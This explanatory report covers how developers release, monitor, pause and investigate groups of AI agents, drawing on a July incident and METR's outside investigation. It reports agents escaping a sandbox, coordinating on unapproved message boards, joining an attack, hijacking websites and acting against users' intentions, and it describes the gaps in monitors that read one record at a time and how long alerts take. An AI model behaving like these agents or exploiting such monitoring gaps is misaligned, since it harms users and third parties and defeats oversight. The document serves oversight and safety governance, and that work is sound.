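Almost none of the six limits were in place at the start. The agents had lasting memory, could read posts from strangers and often had access to their owners' real accounts. Control was also split. OpenClaw's maintainers could change the software but could not recall copies already running on other people's machines. Moltbook could remove a post or an account but could not see what an agent did elsewhere after reading a post. The companies that supplied the models could cut off access, but each saw only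 the agents that used its own models.

The formula for pairs is also most accurate for a public forum, because any agent there can read any other's posts. A single post with harmful instructions could reach agents belonging to thousands of unrelated owners.

Agents' posts on Moltbook are poor evidence of unplanned group behaviour, because owners could tell their agents what to post and readers could not reliably tell whether a post was the agent's own idea or its owner's joke. The live trial by Shapira and colleagues, which also used OpenClaw, had only six agents but recorded who had asked for what. It began in February, after the forum had opened. A staged release would have put a small trial before the open forum. The agents might first have read posts without access to their owners' email or files, then posted in small closed groups, and only later joined an open forum. The forum would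 have been less fun and would have grown more slowly.

### Calls to slow the whole field

Some AI leaders want the whole industry to advance in stages. In a September essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei argued that slowing the growth of AI capabilities by even a year or two would give safety research time to catch up. He did not ask for a complete halt. According to Business Today, the July attack was his most immediate concern, because a more capable group of agents with similar faults could do far more damage. Elon Musk replied, "Dario is right," and Altman agreed to adopt Amodei's proposal for independent evaluators.

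Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, disagreed. ETV Bharat reported that he implied an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary and pointed to Meta's decision to delay a model over safety and security concerns. A company can delay a model by itself, as OpenAI also did with GPT-6.1 Astra, but the delay does not reduce the number of other companies' agents that its product will meet. Anthropic similarly distinguishes pacing within a company, which the company can do alone, from pacing across the field, which needs coordination between companies and governments.

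A new model may also come out before a developer has finished its stages. The coding agent takes nine weeks to pass through the stages to general sale. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.1 at the start of September and Fable 5.2 in November, so if a developer began the stages with one model, its customers could ask for the next before it had finished. Changing the model makes much of the record from earlier stages out of date. The developer could keep the old model until the stages are complete, or move the new one through the early stages while the old one stays on sale. Either way, it would sell an older model for a few weeks while rivals advertise a newer one.

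## Monitoring, stopping and investigating after release

Once an agent product is on general sale, its developer has to notice when groups of agents go wrong, stop them and find out why. Much of this depends on preparation, because the developer can only trace messages that were stored, and can only switch off a single dangerous permission if the software can do so without shutting down the whole product.

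### What the developer must be able to see and stop

For a single agent, the developer needs a record of its instructions, its actions and, where available, its reasoning. For a group, the developer also needs to know which agents are running, whom each one works for, and what each one reads and writes in shared places, with exact times.

Investigators use the time of each action to work out which agent influenced which. The transcripts that METR received after the July attack gave approximate start and end times for each agent but no times for individual actions. OpenAI said it lacked the time and computing to recover them, so the investigators had to estimate them. They checked their method against exact times for 20 actions.

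Developers also need ways to stop part of a product. Right after the attack, OpenAI paused its frontier models in research clusters wherever they could run code or use tools with internet access. It soon restored a more limited way to run code, then decided separately whether each type of work could resume. A developer could similarly stop its customers' agents from writing to shared repositories while still letting them read code and suggest changes. This requires separate switches for each permission, customer and version of the agent.

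A sudden stop can do damage, for example if an agent is halfway through moving a customer's database. Agents should be able to finish or undo the current step before they stop, unless that step is the danger. The developer should also copy any shared files before cleaning them up. OpenAI lost the agents' first message board when it rebuilt its package service.

### Individual records and traffic between agents

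A monitor can detect many group failures by reading each agent's record. METR found that agents often expressed great excitement in their reasoning when they discovered the message board in July, so a monitor reading one of those records could have raised an alarm. But the monitor could not have learned from any single record how many agents were on the board or which ones were directing the others. METR worked this out by tracing messages to the agents that wrote and read them.

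Other failures may leave nothing suspicious in most of the individual agents' records. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* describes a public experiment in which several agents shared a file system. One agent invented a contact list and asked another to use it. The second agent created an empty file whose name implied that it should hold 93 contacts. The other agents took the file as evidence that a real list had been corrupted, and they all tried to recover it, even though people repeatedly told them the list had never existed. On its own, the record of one of these later agents could look like a reasonable attempt to restore lost data. To find the mistake, someone would have to trace the file back to the first two agents.

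Collusion can be just as hard to see in one record. An agent that matches a rival's price may simply be competing. Comparing many sellers over time shows whether they raise prices together and avoid undercutting each other. Overload can also be hard to see in one record, because each agent may send a reasonable number of requests while the group sends far too many.

Traffic can also show that a behaviour is spreading among agents. Suppose 2% of a company's coding agents ask for administrator rights on a normal day, mostly for good reasons. A monitor that reads one record at a time would probably let such a request pass. But suppose 50 agents read the same note and 20 of them then ask for these rights. At the usual rate, only about one would ask, so the note may well have prompted the requests. The developer would still have to check whether all 50 were doing a task that needs those rights.

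"Traffic" has to include shared files, because agents can coordinate without sending messages. This makes monitoring more intrusive, and customers may not want the developer to read their files. As a compromise, the developer could record which agents read and wrote each file, and open the contents only when the pattern looks wrong. These records would be enough to reveal the 20 requests for administrator rights, but probably not the invented contact list, since agents often read and edit the same file.

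### What OpenAI's monitoring covers and costs

The monitoring OpenAI described in August 2026 is a useful example because it comes with time limits and a cost. Before then, the company had focused its monitoring on internal use of its frontier models and on its most advanced reinforcement learning runs, and had not covered all training and other use that involved tools. The new rules cover all reinforcement learning and evaluations with tools for models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. For Astra, they cover all use with tools.

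Classifiers first inspect the model's internal activity as it produces each token. They pass possible problems to automated investigators, which use more computing power to examine the agent's actions, its available reasoning and the full sequence of events. OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes after the system finds something concerning. If the system identifies a likely violation of a critical security boundary, it pages the safety, security and research teams. OpenAI expects these teams to pause the activity if they can't confirm within another 30 minutes that the alert is false.

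Under this rule, a serious alert stops the work unless staff can clear it. In June, the test had continued even after staff followed up an alarm.

The 30-minute target starts when the monitoring system finds the problem, which may be some time after the problem began. According to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents*, a reviewer model checks frontier reinforcement learning and internal use of Codex at the end of each turn and whenever an agent summarises its earlier work. OpenAI is moving towards checks no more than 30 minutes apart. If the check, the alert and the human decision each took the full 30 minutes, an agent could act for 90 minutes before a pause. That would have been fast enough to interrupt the July attack, which lasted more than a day, but it would be too slow for agents deleting files, so a product also needs automatic limits on actions that nobody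 can undo.

Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* reports that when OpenAI replayed the July activity, the expanded system raised an alert about 30 minutes after the agents escaped their sandbox. This is encouraging, but OpenAI already knew what the agents had done. The article also reports a new incident in September, when a model in training reached the internet. The system flagged it within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later. This is only one incident, but OpenAI did not know beforehand what the model would do.

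OpenAI estimates that monitoring a model adds roughly 20% to the computing needed to run it, though this varies considerably between types of work. The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* reports that the company didn't disclose what share of its total computing it monitors, so the total cost of its monitoring is unknown. At the same rate, a developer that spends $1 million a month running agents would pay $200,000 a month to monitor all of them, or $50,000 to monitor the riskiest quarter of them.

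Staff time may be harder to find. Suppose a product has 100,000 runs a day and one in 1,000 sets off a false alarm. If each of these 100 alarms takes half an hour to clear, the developer needs 50 hours of staff time a day. If one run in 100,000 has a serious fault and the monitor always catches it, only about one alarm in 101 is real. Staff may start dismissing alarms too readily, and a rule that pauses work by default after an alarm would interrupt many customers unnecessarily.

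OpenAI described the August system as being for its research and internal use. According to The Next Web, a spokesperson said that the 20% cost reflected internal research and that OpenAI would not pass it on to customers. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) treats external use of Astra separately from the internal monitoring system. In November, OpenAI listed monitoring among the measures it uses from training through deployment, and it listed external deployment as a separate stage.

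Customers should therefore not assume the 30-minute targets or the pause rule cover their agents. They should ask the developer who reviews the records, how quickly someone responds, and who can stop the agents at night. They should also ask what a pause would interrupt. A half-hour pause in a training run mainly wastes time and computing, but in a hospital's admissions system it could delay someone's treatment.

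### Agents from different organisations

Responsibility is harder to assign when agents belong to different organisations. Gradient Institute addressed this in *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems*, written for Australia's industry department and released on 10 August 2026. The paper distinguishes three settings by how much control the organisations share. Each setting has the risks of the one before, plus new ones.

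| Setting | Main risks | Examples of controls | Who can apply them |
|---|---|---|---|
| One organisation governs every agent | Misread messages and faulty handoffs; errors, private data or malicious instructions spreading through the group | Fixed formats for handoffs; different models; an agent that keeps the others on task; saved states to return to | That organisation |
| Several organisations share agreed rules | Conflict or collusion between agents with different interests | Shared identity systems; monitoring across all the agents; circuit breakers that stop suspicious activity | The organisations together, through their agreement |
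| Agents meet on the open internet with no common authority | One party posing as many; damage to shared markets, resources or reputation systems | Narrow permissions; contact only with agents that meet common standards; identities tied to a person or organisation | Each organisation for its own permissions; operators of public infrastructure for most of the rest |

Which setting a product operates in depends on the least governed agent involved. If two companies have a careful agreement but their agents also take messages from strangers, the agreement doesn't cover all the agents involved. In the open setting, much of the infrastructure for checking identities and reputations is not yet widely established. An organisation that can't rely on it can restrict its own agents, but this makes them less useful.

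Gradient Institute offers a framework and a catalogue of controls but does not measure how well the controls work. Its guidance is therefore more useful for finding out who could act than for choosing between controls. It is also written mainly for organisations that deploy agents. The product's developer is often a separate company, which decides what logs, switches and message formats those organisations get.

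These parties depend on one another. For example, a furniture chain's purchasing agent has instructions never to run out of stock. It orders 1,000 tables a week from a manufacturer, whose own agent has instructions to promise only delivery dates that the factory can meet. One week a lorry breaks down, and the manufacturer's agent quotes a longer delivery time. The chain's agent orders 10% more tables as a precaution. The larger order fills up the factory, so the manufacturer's agent quotes an even longer time, and the chain's agent adds another 10%. After seven rounds the weekly order has almost doubled to 1,949 tables, although the shops are selling no more than before.

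Both agents have followed their instructions. The chain can see its sales but not the factory's schedule, while the manufacturer can see the schedule but not the sales. Several parties could limit the damage:

- The chain can cap its agent's orders or have a person approve large increases.
- The manufacturer can have its agent query any large increase in orders before planning production around it.
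- Together, the two companies can agree on an order form that separates expected sales from precautionary stock, keep a joint log, and set a circuit breaker that pauses both agents if orders rise 25% while sales stay flat. In this case it would act in the third round.
- The developer of the purchasing agent can correct the same habit for all its other customers, but only if somebody tells it about the loop.

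The agreement should also name a person at each company who can stop the agents, and say who approves a restart and who pays for the surplus tables. If the chain's agent instead bought from unknown sellers on an open marketplace, the chain would have no joint log or circuit breaker and would have to rely on its own cap or a list of approved suppliers.

Organisations with no agreement between them still need a way to reach each other. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that Hugging Face's analysis counted about 17,600 automated actions over two and a half days. The evidence was on Hugging Face's servers, but nobody connected it with OpenAI's records until 20 July. A developer should publish a contact who can check outside reports against its agents' records at any hour.

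### How an outside investigation works

The work by METR and Redwood Research in July and August is the most detailed example of an outside investigation into a group of agents. On 29 July, METR and OpenAI agreed on seven questions:

1. Which models took part, and what was each one for?
2. What prompts and instructions did the agents have?
3. What were their key actions, and in what order?
4. How did they reason, and how did that change?
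5. Did they take active steps to conceal what they did?
6. Did they collaborate significantly, and how?
7. Did the design of ExploitGym contribute?

OpenAI had asked for the seventh question. It also set the investigation's dates, 26 June to 13 July, which left out the message boards in May and the later break-in at OpenAI.

The three investigators planned to spend two days on site. They began with about 285 transcripts that OpenAI had found by searching for signs of the intrusion. When they pointed out gaps, OpenAI invited them back twice and eventually supplied 1,196 transcripts of agents that had used the main message board, some of which were already in the first set. In all, the investigators spent six days on site and received about 1,300 transcripts. The first set alone would have made agents seem more likely to join an attack than they were, because OpenAI had chosen those transcripts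 for signs of one.

The investigators also spoke to nine OpenAI researchers in some depth. To test whether the records were complete, they picked 100 messages at random and tried to find the agent that had written each one. They concluded that they had records of a little over 90% of the agents' activity on the board. METR took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models for the analysis, worth about $400,000.

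The agreement excluded how well OpenAI's safeguards worked, how far the attackers got, and whether OpenAI's own investigation and planned remedies were adequate. It also excluded how the behaviour arose in training and whether it was part of a wider pattern. METR thought the commercial safeguards against hacking would probably have blocked many of the agents' actions, but could not investigate this. That was probably the most important question for anyone deciding whether to keep Sol on sale.

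METR could publish the general scope and terms of its work. OpenAI could remove any other information that was not already public, and it let METR quote the agents' raw reasoning only 30 times. In return, METR could state whether the redactions had removed anything important to its conclusions, and it said they had not, except where noted in the text. METR also disclosed that worry about discouraging companies from inviting outsiders in future had influenced some of its drafting and redaction decisions, but it stood by its conclusions.

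METR had argued for much more in late July. According to The Decoder, it proposed that AI companies log all incidents and investigate the worst in depth, with independent researchers leading or closely reviewing the work. The researchers would be able to run the models involved, read complete transcripts, interview staff and search the training data. They would examine what caused the behaviour and whether the company's remedy would address it. METR accepts that a full investigation could take weeks or months, and suggests publishing a narrower one first.

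Part of its case is that such incidents are common. METR's *Frontier Risk Report* from May documented 44 cases in which agents deliberately acted against their users' intentions. Companies can also miss incidents in their own records. The Straits Times' *Anthropic reports fourth cybersecurity incident with early version of Claude* reports that Anthropic reviewed 141,006 test sessions after the July attack but overlooked a set that contained another break-in. According to the same article, OpenAI chose not to disclose that its agents had hijacked a German-language wiki and other sites until Reuters reported it.

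### Complaints about the terms

OpenAI arranged further outside assessments in November. Its *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire as the four assessors. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) objects that OpenAI can in many cases approve the members of the teams and choose which staff they speak to. It also says the terms differ widely between the four assessors and fall short of the "employee-like access" Altman had promised. Mother Jones discloses that its parent company is suing OpenAI over copyright. But Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), also concludes that the arrangement does not meet Altman's commitment, although he is glad it exists and thinks well of the assessors.

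The complaint about choosing staff is stronger than a general complaint about redactions. A company has good reasons to redact customers' data or details that would help an attacker. Letting the company under investigation decide who may answer questions is harder to justify, because the people it leaves out may be the ones who saw the problem.

Some of the terms reduce this concern. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) says that a team of six will work inside OpenAI for four months. The team may publicly explain the conditions and limits of its work, which would help readers judge how much to trust its findings. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a shorter assignment, a six-week review of OpenAI's own alignment tests.

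METR has broader terms at Anthropic than at OpenAI. CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* reports that six METR employees have access broadly comparable to that of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. They can publish without the company's approval, with redactions limited to material such as customer data, legally privileged information and certain details of how models are built. For its earlier eight-week investigation of the break-ins at Anthropic, METR was to see transcripts from outside the period of the incidents, which it could not do at OpenAI. Wider access lets investigators follow evidence beyond the original questions, though it does not guarantee a better investigation.

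ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* describes the November assessments as focusing on training, evaluations and monitoring inside OpenAI. The assessments may improve the models customers receive, but if a company's agents damaged a customer's repository, the company would need a separate investigation, with records from the customer and from any other developer whose agents were involved.

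### From an incident back to the release decision

The developer should decide before release which incidents will reopen the decision. The rules below are one possible set.

| Incident | Immediate action | Release decision |
|---|---|---|
| Agents open an unapproved channel but do no damage | Copy the contents and close the channel | Keep the current limits; run new group tests before raising any of them |
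| Agents use such a channel to gain unauthorised access | Suspend the relevant permission for all customers | Restrict the product until the fix passes a group test that recreates the incident |
| A serious fault spreads between customers with safeguards on | Stop every agent running the affected version | Withdraw that version, or separate the agents if tests show that this stops the spread |
| The same model misbehaves in a group elsewhere, including in an internal test | Search the product's records for the same behaviour | Run new tests with the product's safeguards on; restrict it if the behaviour appears |

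The last rule would have applied to Sol in July. OpenAI would have had to test groups of Sol agents with the commercial safeguards and publish, or at least record, whatever it decided about the product.

One incident can be enough to justify new tests even though it gives a poor estimate of how often the fault occurs. In the earlier calculation, the developer put the chance of a serious group fault at 2%, and a test was worth a delay costing up to $300,000. If the developer raises that estimate to 50% after an incident and the other figures stay the same, the limit rises to $7.5 million. A single incident is weaker grounds for permanent withdrawal, since the developer may be able to fix the fault.

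Stopping agents should take less authority than restarting them. The person on call should be able to pause a product without permission or proof that the danger is real. A restart should need approval from a group that includes safety and security staff and at least one senior leader, and the product's sales team should not control the vote. In July, OpenAI's leaders did not know what staff had seen, so the people who approve a restart should receive the original alert and the investigators' findings directly, as well as the product team's summary.

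Customers can restrict their own agents sooner and should not have to wait for the developer. Courts may also become involved, since California sued OpenAI in November. ITPro reports that the state's attorney general called the Hugging Face attack one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control". The allegation, which OpenAI can contest, concerns the wider pattern that METR's agreement had excluded.

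An incident may also show that the release rules are out of date. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) notes that most of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework dates from 2023. Rewriting the rules can take months, so a developer should immediately add the incident to its standard group tests and run those tests on every later version of the product. It should lift a restriction only after the repaired product has passed the tests and staff have cleaned up what the agents left behind.
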